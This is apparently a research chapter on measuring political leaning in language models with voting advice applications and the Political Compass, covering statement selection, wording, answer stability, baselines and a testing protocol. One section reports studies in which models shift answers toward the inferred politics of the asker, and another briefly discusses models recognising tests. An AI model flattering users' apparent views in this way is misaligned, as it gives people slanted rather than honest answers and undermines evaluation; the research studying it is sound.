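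In a voting advice application, the point of comparison depends on the parties' answers and on the analyst, rather than the designer, who selects the parties and averages the scores. This makes the result easier to interpret for one election but harder to compare with results from another. The user, or the researcher when a language model answers, can give chosen statements double weight. The editors still influence how much each topic counts through the number of statements they give it.

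The publisher chooses and words the statements, although the parties' answers determine which drafts the editors can use. Both decisions can greatly affect the result. Walgrave et al. (2009) found that different selections of statements favour different parties, and Bruinsma found in *Measuring Congruence Between Voters and Parties in Online Surveys* that wording can change how close voters and parties appear to be.

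## How much the choice and wording of statements change the result

The builders of a voting advice application draft more statements than they publish, and choosing different statements from the same drafts could give users different results. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) measured how much the results differ, using data from the Belgian application Doe de Stemtest.

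### Half a million versions of one questionnaire

For the 2007 general election, political scientists from four Belgian universities drew up a shortlist of 50 statements, such as "Gay couples should be allowed to adopt children", and used 36 of them in the published tool. They had tried to balance the shortlist across issues and between left-wing and right-wing wording, and the parties had already responded to all 50 statements. In April 2007, a polling firm put the 50 statements to a random sample of 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians, who could agree, disagree or stay neutral.

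Walgrave and colleagues randomly drew 500,000 of the about 937 billion possible sets of 36 statements from a pool of 50 and treated each set as a finished VAA. For each set, they found every respondent's closest party and calculated the share of respondents matched to each party. The voters, their answers and the parties' answers stayed the same, so only the selection of statements could change the result.

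| Party or alliance | Average share of matches | Standard deviation, equal weights | Standard deviation, weighted statements | Vote share in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists (SP.A-Spirit) | 39.2% | 7.2 | 8.2 | 16.3% |
| Christian Democrats (CD&V-N-VA) | 16.0% | 4.1 | 5.1 | 29.6% |
| Vlaams Belang (far right) | 12.5% | 3.6 | 3.7 | 19.0% |
| Liberals (VLD-Vivant) | 6.8% | 3.9 | 8.4 | 18.8% |
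| Groen! (greens) | 3.8% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 6.3% |

Depending on the set of statements, the Christian Democrats received between 5% and 32% of the matches, the Liberals between 0.3% and 23%, and Vlaams Belang between 4% and 26%. These are the most extreme results in half a million attempts. The shares roughly followed a bell curve, so about 95% of the sets should have given the Christian Democrats between 8% and 24%, which is still a threefold difference even though every set came from the same carefully vetted list.

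Any two sets of 36 statements drawn from the same 50 have at least 22 in common, and about 26 on average. Questionnaires written separately by two teams could easily differ more, since they might share very few statements.

Any bias in the shortlist also affects every set drawn from it. On average, the Socialists were the closest party for 39% of respondents, although they won only 16% of the vote. Some difference is expected because people don't vote on policies alone. But Walgrave and colleagues also think another list could favour other parties, and the size of that effect can't be measured by drawing sets from one list.

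In a repeat of the simulation, a statement counted more for a party whose manifesto said more about the issue, and the average standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5 percentage points. Most of this increase came from the Liberals, and the figure for Groen! fell. Without the Liberals, the average rises only from about 4.4 to 4.8, so the evidence that weighting makes the choice of statements matter more is fairly weak.

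Real questionnaires can also give the same person different advice. Walgrave and colleagues cite a comparison by Kleinnijenhuis and Krouwel of people who used both StemWijzer and Kieskompas for the 2006 Dutch election. Only 43% received the same advice from both. StemWijzer recommended the Socialist Party to 28% of the sample, and Kieskompas recommended it to 12%.

Walgrave and colleagues consider the statements the most probable cause of such differences. But these two tools also differ in their answer scales, their sources for party positions and their methods of matching users to parties, so the choice of statements probably explains only part of the disagreement.

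### Which selections favour which parties

The simulation drew its sets of statements at random, so it could not show what kind of statement helps which party. Lefevere and Walgrave (2014), in *A perfect match*, studied this with the same Belgian tool. Their benchmark was the simple theory that people vote for the party nearest to them on a left–right scale. When the questionnaire contained more left–right statements, more left-wing voters matched with left-wing parties and more right-wing voters with right-wing parties. However, these questionnaires also favoured parties with more extreme left–right positions.

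Lefevere and Walgrave also found that parties did worse when the questionnaire included more statements on salient issues. In 2009, Walgrave and colleagues had expected parties to benefit from statements on issues they "own", where they have a strong reputation and a popular position. Both can be true, since a salient issue may be owned by another party or by none. But together they make it hard for an editor to predict which party an extra statement will help.

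The share of left–right statements also affects how strongly a language model appears to lean. In the 26 applications that Van Camp and colleagues compared, the share of statements on the economic conflict between left and right ranged from 12% for the Finnish broadcaster YLE to 40% for Vote Compass. A hypothetical model might side with a left-wing party on 90% of these statements and with a right-wing party on the other 10%, and agree with each party on half of everything else. With YLE's share, it would agree 55% with the left-wing party and 45% with the right-wing one. With Vote Compass's share, the same views would produce scores of 66% and 34%, more than tripling the gap.

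Choosing questions deliberately can change the result much more than choosing them at random. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* used Smartvote data to find the questions that most favoured each party in the canton of St. Gallen. A questionnaire with only the 12 best questions for the Greens increased their share of the top recommendations by 120%, and the largest increase for any party was 261%.

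This is a worst case, because an editor would need to know in advance how voters and candidates will answer. But a researcher testing a language model has both the model's answers and the parties' answers, and could accidentally cause a similar distortion by dropping "unsuitable" questions afterwards. It is safer to decide which questions to exclude before the model answers any.

### "Allow" and "forbid"

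Builders also have to decide how to word each statement. In a survey experiment from the 1940s, 54% of people asked whether to forbid public speeches against democracy said yes, while 75% of those asked whether to allow them said no. One explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsher, so people are reluctant to agree with it.

Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016), in *Positive vs. Negative*, tested how wording affects answers in a real voting advice application, the version of Kieskompas for the 2014 municipal election in Utrecht. They varied 16 of its 30 statements. Six had versions with opposite words, such as allowing or banning polluting cars in the city centre. The other ten had versions with and without an explicit negation such as "not". The website assigned visitors to the versions at random. The researchers left out minors, people who finished within two minutes and those who gave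 the same answer throughout, and analysed the remaining 31,112 users.

Answers were coded from 1 to 5 so that a higher number always meant a more favourable view of the subject, for example of polluting cars in the centre. For the six statements with opposite words, the average was 3.03 with the positive wording and 3.08 with the negative wording, as if one user in 20 had moved one step on the scale. With explicit negations, the difference was smaller (2.98 against 3.00).

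Holleman and colleagues report an effect size of 0.13 for words like "allow" and "ban", and 0.05 for explicit negations. Both are relative to how much the average answer varies between statements. Individual answers vary much more, and relative to that variation, the effect of words like "allow" and "ban" would be only about 0.04.

The effect of opposite words was larger among users with the lowest combined level of education and political interest (effect size 0.39) than among those with the highest (0.06). The effects also varied in size and direction between statements. From six statements, the researchers roughly estimated that 80% of the effects lie between −0.59 and +0.69 scale points. Effects in opposite directions cancel out in the average, but each can still change a user's agreement with a party. The researchers did not test whether the wording changed which party came first.

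*Stemadvies via internet*, by Holleman, Kamoen and de Vreese, describes three small pilot studies from the same project. In one, 150 people answered 30 statements adapted from StemWijzer, and the wording made a significant difference on nine. Only four of those effects went in the expected direction. When one group read that all Islamic schools must stay open and the other that they must close, support for the schools was 3.80 in the first group and 2.85 in the second. In another pilot, the wording made a difference on 10 of 25 statements. Chance alone should produce only one or two significant results in each study, so most of these effects are probably real, but samples of about 150 people are too small to measure their size precisely.

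Some of the pairs were not exact opposites either. One group of respondents judged whether soft drugs should be fully legalised, and the other judged whether soft drugs should be banned. Someone who is happy with the Dutch practice of tolerating them could reject both statements.

Changing the heading above a statement had less effect. In the same Utrecht experiment, van de Pol (*Voting wiser*, 2016) varied the headings of 17 statements. For example, a proposal to raise parking charges appeared under either "Nature and environment", a theme associated with the left, or "Mobility", which van de Pol classed as right-wing. The heading made a significant difference to answers on five statements, though one of these shifted in the unexpected direction. On average, a right-wing heading moved answers 0.01 points to the right on the five-point scale. The largest effect, on a statement about helping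 children with language difficulties, was 0.085 points, equivalent to one user in 12 moving one step.

Real tools also have political framing in the statements themselves. In 2012, a StemWijzer statement was about cutting spending on new roads, while one in Kieskompas was about building more roads to solve traffic jams. In the thesis's conclusion, van de Pol argues that such framing must have larger effects than a heading of one or two words. This is plausible, especially as some users may have overlooked the headings, but the experiment did not test it.

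### When the respondent is a language model

The Belgian figures describe 1,000 people with different opinions, whereas a language model is a single respondent. In *Large Means Left* (2025), each model answers the Wahl-O-Mat's statements with yes, neutral or no, and the party nearest to it may depend on which statements are selected. The Belgian simulation does not show how often the nearest party changes for one respondent, because opposite switches cancel out in the parties' shares. If 50 voters switch from the Socialists to the Liberals and 50 others switch the other way, the shares stay the same.

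The nearest party changes more easily when the parties' scores are close together. The table shows the effect of a model changing one answer in a Wahl-O-Mat with 38 equally weighted statements.

| The party's own answer | Model changes from agree to neutral | Model changes from agree to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | −1.3 points | −2.6 points |
| Neutral | +1.3 points | No change |
| Disagree | +1.3 points | +2.6 points |

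Changing an answer from agree to disagree moves the gap between two parties on opposite sides of the statement by 5.3 points, because one party's score falls while the other's rises. Replacing a statement can move the gap by at most the same amount. In Graham and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1, one changed answer could be enough to put the Left party ahead of the Greens, but closing the gap between the Greens and the AfD would take 12.

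A different selection of statements could change which party comes first when two parties have similar answers. In a made-up example, a model gives the same answer as party A on 33 of 38 statements, as party B on 32 and as party C on 9. A and B disagree with each other on 5 statements, while A and C disagree on 30. If the editors drew a new set of 38 from a large pool of similar statements, A's lead over B would fall between about −9 and +14 percentage points in 95% of cases, and B would often come first. A's lead over C would vary more, between about 43 and 83 points in 95% of cases, but would stay far from zero.

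Changing the statements should thus be more likely to change the order of a model's two closest parties than the finding that it is far from a party at the other end of politics. This prediction is inferred from the scoring formula and assumes that the new statements resemble the old ones. The Belgian simulation did not test it, but a researcher could do so by repeating the simulation with a language model's answers in place of the voters'.

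The experiments on wording are weaker evidence about language models, because the effects were strongest among users with little education and little interest in politics, and a model has no obvious equivalent of either. A model could be less sensitive than people to the difference between "allow" and "ban", or much more sensitive, and only experiments with models can show which.

### Reducing the influence of the selection

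The easiest improvement is to publish an interval with every score, which researchers can calculate by bootstrapping. They draw 38 statements at random from the 38 in the questionnaire, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the scores for this new set, repeat the procedure thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In the example, the interval around the model's 87% agreement with party A would run from roughly 76% to 98%.

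Barmettler gives 95% bootstrap intervals, based on 10,000 repetitions, for all agreement scores. Such an interval shows how much a score depends on the questionnaire if the researcher resamples statements, or on which members of a party took part if the researcher resamples politicians.

An interval based on single statements can be too narrow if several of them concern the same subject. A model that wants stricter climate rules will probably give matching answers to all the climate statements, so they provide less information than the same number of statements on separate subjects. As an extreme case, *Recommender Systems for Democracy* describes a questionnaire that contains both a question and its negation, which doubles the question's weight. Drawing whole topics instead of single statements deals with this problem. But no interval can reveal a bias throughout the questionnaire, because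 every set drawn comes from the same statements.

Pooling several elections adds new statements, which makes the result depend less on any one selection. The four Wahl-O-Mat editions for the federal elections from 2013 to 2025 contain 152 statements, and quadrupling the number of statements roughly halves the width of the confidence interval around a model's score. Parties change their positions, so the researcher should compare the model with the parties' answers from the same year, calculate a score for each edition and then average the scores. The separate scores are also worth publishing, because if a model is closest to the Greens in all four editions, one year's selection of statements is unlikely to be the reason.

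Researchers can also word the statements so that left-wing and right-wing parties agree with about the same number of them, which keeps a tendency to agree from favouring either side. Walgrave and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2006 Dutch election which found that some statements in the country's two main voting advice applications favoured left-wing or right-wing parties. Anyone testing a model can correct an imbalance by reweighting the statements, or by presenting each one in both its original and reversed wording and averaging the results.

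Reversing a statement can be difficult. In the StemWijzer pilot, the researchers could not turn a proposal for extra spending on roads into one for less spending, because the political debate was about whether to spend more or the same amount. They instead asked whether the extra spending was good or bad.

The parties also answered only the original statement, so we can only presume that a party that agreed with it would disagree with the reverse. Holleman and colleagues warn that a change of wording distorts the comparison between parties and users more if it affects them differently than if it shifts both in the same way. The main result should therefore come from the original wording, with the reversed wording used as a check.

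Translation also changes the wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* tests models on the official versions of the Political Compass in different languages. The researchers point out that this design alone cannot separate a model's behaviour from differences between the translations. With a VAA, it is safest to start with the language the parties answered in.

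Reporting a separate score for each issue lets readers see how much each topic contributes and apply their own weights. In Van Camp and colleagues' data, education accounted for 13% of the Wahl-O-Mat's statements but 2% of Doe de Stemtest's. A model that agreed with the left mainly on education could therefore look more left-wing in the German tool than in the Belgian one. Scores for single issues are imprecise, however. If a topic has five statements, changing one answer from agree to disagree can move a party's score by 20 points, so reporting by issue works best with statements from several editions.

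These remedies are more limited for the Political Compass because it has no new editions to pool, but researchers can still resample its items. If a model strongly took the left-wing side on 14 of the 18 economic propositions and the right-wing side, just as strongly, on the other four, it would score about −5.6 on the economic axis, assuming average weights. The 95% interval would run from roughly −9.4 to −1.7. This is evidence that the model's answers lean left, but a different selection of similar propositions could place it almost anywhere from just left of centre to the far left of the map.

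## Whether a model's answers are stable enough to score

Resampling a questionnaire's items shows how much a score depends on which items are included, but it assumes that the model's answers are fixed, and often they aren't. A model may agree with a statement under one instruction and disagree under another, which leaves no single set of answers to score.

Unstable answers affect voting advice applications as much as the Political Compass. Even when a VAA statement is concrete and the parties' answers are on record, the model's answer depends on a prompt that a researcher wrote. Suppose a model would agree with one party on 90% of the statements and with another on 20%, but it answers a quarter of all statements at random, with agree and disagree equally likely. If the random answers are spread evenly across the statements and neither party is ever neutral, the expected scores are 80% and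 27.5%, so the gap shrinks from 70 points to 52.5. On the Political Compass, the same randomness would pull both coordinates towards the centre.

Random instability makes a model look more moderate than its settled answers would. A prompt that pushes many answers the same way is a worse problem, because it can move the score in either direction and repeating the prompt will not average out the error.

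### What happened to Political Compass scores in 2024

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues ran the Political Compass on up to ten models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, to zero, so differences between the answers came from the prompts.

The researchers first showed the models each proposition with the four options but no instruction to pick one. Three of the four GPT models never gave a usable answer, and the fourth gave only one. The two Mistral models gave usable answers most often, but still failed to do so on about a quarter of the propositions. Two of the researchers read 100 of the unusable replies. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, in 63 it gave arguments for both sides, and only six were plain refusals.

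Röttger and colleagues conclude that when a researcher has to force a model to take a side, the side it picks is weak evidence about the model. To methodologists who use forced choice on people, this seems slightly too strong, since a reluctant answer can still show which way someone leans. But that argument holds only if different ways of forcing a model produce the same answer, or at least get it to answer.

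The models often didn't give usable answers. The researchers tried four increasingly severe instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a claim that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models gave almost no usable answers under any of them. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences, while one version of GPT-3.5 complied more as the threats got worse.

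The best-known result comes from changing only the opening question put to the two most compliant models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, for example from "What is your opinion on the following proposition" to "What is your view". Across ten such wordings, the two positions furthest apart were (−3.6, −5.2) and (−6.0, −3.5) for Mistral, and (−1.5, −1.9) and (−3.2, −4.4) for GPT-3.5. Both pairs are about three points apart, further than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the Political Compass website's map for the 2020 election.

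That comparison partly reflects where the website placed the two candidates, which must have been less than three points apart on a map 20 points wide. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings. The experiment is good evidence against quoting exact coordinates but much weaker evidence against reporting which quarter these models landed in.

GPT-3.5 both agreed and disagreed with 23 of the 62 Political Compass propositions, depending on the wording, and Mistral did so with 14. When the models wrote free text instead, many agreements turned into disagreements, and about two thirds of the changes on economic propositions were to the right. The models also contradicted themselves in free text, GPT-3.5 on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10, across ten writing tasks such as a blog post or an opinion piece.

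### A stricter test with voting advice statements

In the same year, Ceron and colleagues built a dataset called ProbVAA to test which answers to VAA statements stay consistent when the prompt changes. It contains 239 statements from VAAs for elections between 2021 and 2023 in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement, and native speakers wrote two reversed versions, one by adding "not" and one by replacing a word with its opposite. "Air traffic is to be taxed more heavily" could become "is not to be taxed more heavily" and "is to be taxed less heavily". With the originals, this makes 1,434 sentences. The models received English translations because their developers had not trained them to follow instructions in the original languages.

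A statement had to pass five tests before its answer counted:

1. The researchers put the statement into an instruction and collected 30 replies. The 95% interval around the share of positive replies had to exclude both 45% and 55%. About 22 of the 30 replies must point the same way for this, which would happen less than 2% of the time if the model were tossing a coin.
2. The model had to keep its position when the two answer labels changed places.
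3. It had to keep its position on all three paraphrases.
4. It had to reverse its position on the version with "not".
5. It had to reverse its position on the version with the opposite word.

The researchers repeated this with six different instructions. They also asked six students to answer the original, paraphrased and reversed versions of 50 of the statements. The table gives Cohen's kappa for these 50 statements. A kappa of 1 means the two answers always match, and 0 means they match as often as they would by chance. A consistent respondent should be close to −1 on the reversed versions. The last column covers all 239 original statements.

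| Respondent | Paraphrase | Added "not" | Opposite word | Same answer under all six instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 36% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 | 67% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 83% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 | 75% |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 | not tested |

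Llama 2 70B answered paraphrases as consistently as the students did, but no model came close to the students on the reversed versions. The two smallest models did no better there than random answers. Testing only paraphrases would have made Llama 2 70B look as reliable as the students.

The students were not perfectly consistent either, and they may have had good reasons. Someone who thinks air taxes are about right can reject both "more heavily" and "less heavily". The opposite-word test therefore discards some answers that make sense, but this can't explain why models did so much worse than people on the same sentences.

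Larger models generally gave more reliable answers. Ceron and colleagues conclude that only models with at least 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) could reliably be said to lean left. They tested only six models from four developers, so this is a loose pattern rather than a measured threshold. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports something similar for parliamentary motions, which are concrete, like VAA statements. Smaller models sometimes switched between for and against when the researchers reworded the prompt, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini were highly stable. The models' overall closeness to the parties stayed consistent under every wording.

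The reliable statements are not a random sample, so scoring only those may leave out exactly the topics on which a model has no settled answer. Two models also end up being scored on different statements. A score on reliable statements is best read alongside the share of statements that were reliable and the score on all statements.

### The always-agree baseline

A model that tends to agree with any statement can appear to have a political leaning without holding one. The always-agree baseline shows how large this effect can be. On a VAA, the baseline's agreement with a party is the share of statements the party agrees with. If the tool gives partial credit, half the share on which the party is neutral is added.

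Suppose a left-wing party agrees with 60% of the statements, a right-wing party agrees with 40%, and each rejects the rest. A respondent that always agrees then scores 60% with the left and 40% with the right, a 20-point gap that comes only from how the editors worded the statements. A respondent that always disagrees gets the opposite result. If a model's gap is no larger than this, its tendency to agree could explain all of it.

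Because the wording in ProbVAA favours left and centre parties, Ceron and colleagues looked at rejected statements separately. On the statements that Llama 2 70B reliably rejected, its match was 10% with left-wing parties, 5.1% with centre parties and 2.5% with right-wing parties. The percentages are low, presumably because few statements passed every test and were also rejected.

The Political Compass is imbalanced in the other direction, as the reconstructed weights suggested. Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded the propositions by hand and found 36 on which agreement is right-wing or authoritarian and 20 on which it is left-wing or libertarian. On their scale from −2 to +2, someone who mildly agrees with everything scores +0.26. A habit of agreeing would make a model look more right-wing on this test,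 so it can't explain why models score on the left.

### Left on welfare, firm on crime

From the statements that passed every test, Ceron and colleagues also calculated how far each model supported each of eight policies, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score corrects for some policies having more statements in favour than against. A value near zero could mean mixed answers or too few reliable ones, so they marked the policies on which a model reliably answered fewer than six statements on average.

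All the medium-sized and large models gave answers that strongly supported a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, and most gave answers that moderately supported liberal economic policy and restrained public spending. Only the answers from GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 clearly supported environmental protection, and only those from GPT-3.5 and the two larger Llama 2 models leaned towards law and order.

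A habit of saying yes probably doesn't explain the law-and-order result, because a model with that habit should fail the tests with reversed statements. However, the result rests on few statements. A single score for agreement with left-wing parties would have hidden it, no matter how stable that score was.

### Why phrasing can matter a lot and very little

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer work seems at first to disagree about whether the problem remains.

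Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on the Political Compass. For each model they drew 300 combinations of prompt settings, including 14 languages, five instructions, several introductions and different symbols and orders for the options. They then split the variance of each coordinate into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(C)=E_s\left[\operatorname{Var}(C\mid s)\right]+\operatorname{Var}_s\left(E[C\mid s]\right)$$

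Here $C$ is the coordinate and $s$ is one combination of settings. The first part is how much the coordinate varies when the prompt stays the same, for example because the model gives "agree" a probability of 55% and "disagree" 45%. The second part is how much the expected coordinate changes from one prompt to another.

Language was among the most influential settings, producing shifts with standard deviations of about 0.5 to 0.8 points. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the two most distant of 14 languages would usually be 1.7 to 2.7 points apart, not far from the difference Röttger and colleagues found between their wordings. Languages with little training text did not shift the scores more than French or German did. Debevc and colleagues attribute the shifts mostly to translation and to how models process each language, and do not take them as evidence that a model has different political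 leanings in Slovenian.

When they lowered the temperature, the first part of the variance shrank and the second grew, while the total stayed roughly flat for the larger models. A single prompt at temperature zero gives the same answer every time, but this only hides the uncertainty, because a slightly different prompt could change the answer.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* also finds that such settings hardly move the average score. In its experiments with four small open models, the wording of the prompt and further training both had significant effects, and the effects of training on political and non-political text did not clearly differ. A comparison of a model before and after retraining therefore needs a control model retrained on neutral text, since some of the change in score may be unrelated to the politics of the data.

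Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave seven models the Political Compass with ten introductory phrasings taken from Röttger and colleagues' study. Differences between models explained 96.9% of the variance in the economic score and 94.8% in the social score, while differences in phrasing explained about 0.5% and 0.6%.

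These percentages are shares of the variance, so they depend on how much the tested models differ from one another. Suppose changing the phrasing moves every model's score with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the models themselves differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, phrasing accounts for 0.25 / (9 + 0.25), or under 3% of the variance. If they differ with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, phrasing accounts for half of the variance, even though the models are no more sensitive to it.

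Phrasing can also move models in opposite directions. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, asking how the model "perceives" a proposition produced the more left-wing of the two extreme positions for Mistral and the more right-wing one for GPT-3.5. Averaging each phrasing's effect over all models would cancel out much of these opposite shifts and leave them in the unexplained remainder. That remainder is only 2.6% and 4.6% in Sakhawat and colleagues' data. Even if all of it came from such opposite reactions, phrasing would have moved the scores at most about a quarter as much as the choice of model did.

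The newer result is evidence that introductory phrasing rarely changes which of two clearly different models is further left, but it does not cover everything that can vary in a prompt. Sakhawat and colleagues left the propositions unchanged because rewording a standard test could alter what it measures. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) varied more parts of the prompt on two personality tests. In most of its 13 small models, changes to the task instruction and the option symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the item did. A study that checks only paraphrases may therefore miss larger sources of variation.

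The role assigned to a model affects its answers most. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models a 70-item questionnaire similar to the Political Compass, once without a role and once with each of 12 political roles, such as a hardline authoritarian. They point out that their result differs from that of Sakhawat and colleagues because they varied the role, while Sakhawat and colleagues varied the wording.

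| Study | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sakhawat and colleagues | 7 models, 10 phrasings | Model explains about 95–97% of the variance, phrasing under 1% |
| Bućan and colleagues | 7 models, 12 roles and no role | Role explains 88–93% on the two main axes, model under 3% |
| Debevc and colleagues | 300 prompt combinations for each of 8 models | Language typically shifts a coordinate by 0.5–0.8 points |
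| Schwager and colleagues | 13 small models, personality tests | Instruction and option symbols usually matter more than paraphrases |

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the share for roles is large partly because they wrote the roles to cover the whole political spectrum. When given no role, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose the questionnaire's neutral option for 81.6% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose it for 6.4%. A test without that option would make the two models look equally willing to take sides.

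Answers can also change between days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) had five chatbot configurations rate 40 actions of American presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Two runs of the same chatbot on the same day gave ratings with opposite signs in less than 1% of cases for the Claude models and almost 4% for Gemini. Runs on consecutive days differed more, most likely because the order of the 40 actions changed.

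Vasilyev also found three changes to the services during the month that shifted the ratings but were barely visible, or not visible at all, in the interface. For example, Claude Opus 5 gave much more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor came out. The models were rating policies, not answering a VAA, but a public chatbot's party ranking could shift overnight in the same way.

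### Who seems to be asking

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether a model's score depends on who appears to be asking. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass, from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and from Pew's surveys of Americans, for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. The full experiment produced 30,990 responses.

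The researchers first asked the models all the questions without any introduction. They then repeated 587 of the questions with an added line about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and kept the wording and options the same. For the 500 survey questions that most divided the two parties, they counted how often a model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

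| Apparent asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

With the Republican introduction, the share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On the Political Compass, five of the six models crossed into the right half of the researchers' scale, which runs from −2 to +2. GPT-5, for example, moved from −1.07 to +0.47. GPT-4o also moved right but stayed in the left half.

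Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models adapt to an imagined questioner even when the prompt doesn't mention one. They asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When the asker wasn't introduced, the models named the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time, compared with 87% for an asker introduced as progressive and 19% for one introduced as conservative. When asked to describe this unidentified asker, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format.

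The shift is large and appears in every model, but it is less clear how to interpret it. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can also be read as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the effect. The pattern was the same but weaker when the introduction instead named a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, which is harder to misread as a role to play.

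They also report that the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by the distance between distributions of answers. The difference is smaller in the percentages above, and a model whose answers already match Democrats' on three quarters of the questions has little room to move further left. Bućan and colleagues found the same pattern with roles. Models moved further for right-wing economic roles than for left-wing ones but ended up closer to the left-wing target because they had started near it.

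The earlier *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) does not show the same asymmetry. All models changed their answers somewhat when the user claimed an identity, but GPT-4o's default answers were slightly closer to those it gave a self-declared Republican than to those it gave a self-declared Democrat. That study's questions were about the election and its candidates, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

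To test whether the left lean disappears with an ordinary user, Törnberg and Schimmel posed the 30 most partisan questions as three such users. Posing as a student doing homework made no difference. Posing as an "ordinary American" or a retiree moved the answers slightly to the right, by less than a tenth of the shift that the conservative Republican caused. The default score therefore seems close to what a user who reveals no politics would get, though it is a poor guide to the answers given to users who have revealed theirs.

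A model's answers to VAA statements may also shift when users reveal their politics. Törnberg and Schimmel did not test any VAA statements, but a German who says she votes AfD before asking about a speed limit gives the model the same kind of cue they studied.

### Recalling the parties' answers

VAA publishers put the parties' answers online, so a model may have been trained on them. In Dalerci and colleagues' test, the best models got 67.1% of the parties' answers right. A model would get about that score if it had memorised half the answers and guessed the rest among three options. But a model can also infer that the Greens favour a speed limit without having seen their answer, so the score does not show how many answers it memorised.

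Knowing the parties' published answers would not by itself make a model lean to one side, because the lists contain every party's position. Recall becomes a problem if the training text discusses a statement mostly in one party's terms, or if the prompt gives the model a party role. Bućan and colleagues describe an experiment by Batzner and colleagues in which six commercial models played the leaders of German parliamentary groups and answered 418 VAA statements. A model that moves towards a party in that setting may just be reproducing the party's programme.

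With web search, a model can look up an answer instead of recalling it. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) describes Wahl.Chat, a German tool that gives a language model passages from party manifestos and current web pages. That is useful for voters, but a researcher who leaves search on can't tell whether the model answered the statement itself or looked up an answer.

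Voting advice applications offer a good test of whether a model is recalling published answers, because a new edition contains statements and party answers that were not public when developers trained older models. If an older model agrees with the parties about as much on the new edition as on earlier ones, memory of the published answers is unlikely to explain the agreement. The Political Compass doesn't allow this test because it has no new editions, and people have been discussing its propositions online for 25 years.

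### Recognising a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, asked people and language models to rank prompts by how likely a real user would be to type them. The prompts came from real chats, fill-in templates, and a language model that had seen real examples. People ranked the template prompts first 24.7% of the time and the real ones 39.2%. Language models ranked the templates first 15.5% of the time and the real prompts 39.5%, and their rankings agreed with one another much more than people's did.

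Chalkidis found that template prompts and more natural ones produced different political scores for the same model. The prompts also differed in wording, which could explain the result, so the study does not show that recognising a test changes the answers. Neither questionnaire has an advantage on this point, because a policy statement from a voting advice application followed by "agree, neutral, disagree" looks as much like a test as a Political Compass proposition.

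Most of the direct evidence on the reliability of VAA answers therefore comes from the older models that Ceron and colleagues tested. The large studies of variance used the Political Compass and similar tests. Researchers could repeat them with Smartvote without translating anything, because its questions exist in German, French, Italian and English.

### A minimal protocol

None of the studies described here took every precaution that later studies showed to be important. A researcher who wants a party ranking that others can trust could combine the precautions as follows.

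1. Record the exact model version, the date and all settings, and switch off web search. Decide which statements to exclude before the model answers any.
2. Send each statement in a new conversation, in the language and wording that the parties answered.
3. Ask first without forcing a choice, ten times per statement, and report how often the model declines, argues both sides or answers "neutral".
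4. For the main score, use three differently worded instructions, each with its own option symbols, and present the options in both orders. Collect ten replies for each combination.
5. Repeat this with one paraphrase and one negated version of every statement. Report the share of statements on which the model keeps its position on the paraphrase and reverses it on the negation, and give the party scores for those statements beside the scores for all of them.
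6. Score an always-agree, an always-disagree and a random respondent on the same statements.
7. Repeat the main run with three askers: an ordinary voter, a supporter of a left-wing party and a supporter of a right-wing party. Publish these scores separately, since their average describes no real user.
8. Say that one party is closer to the model than another only if this holds under all six combinations of instruction and order.

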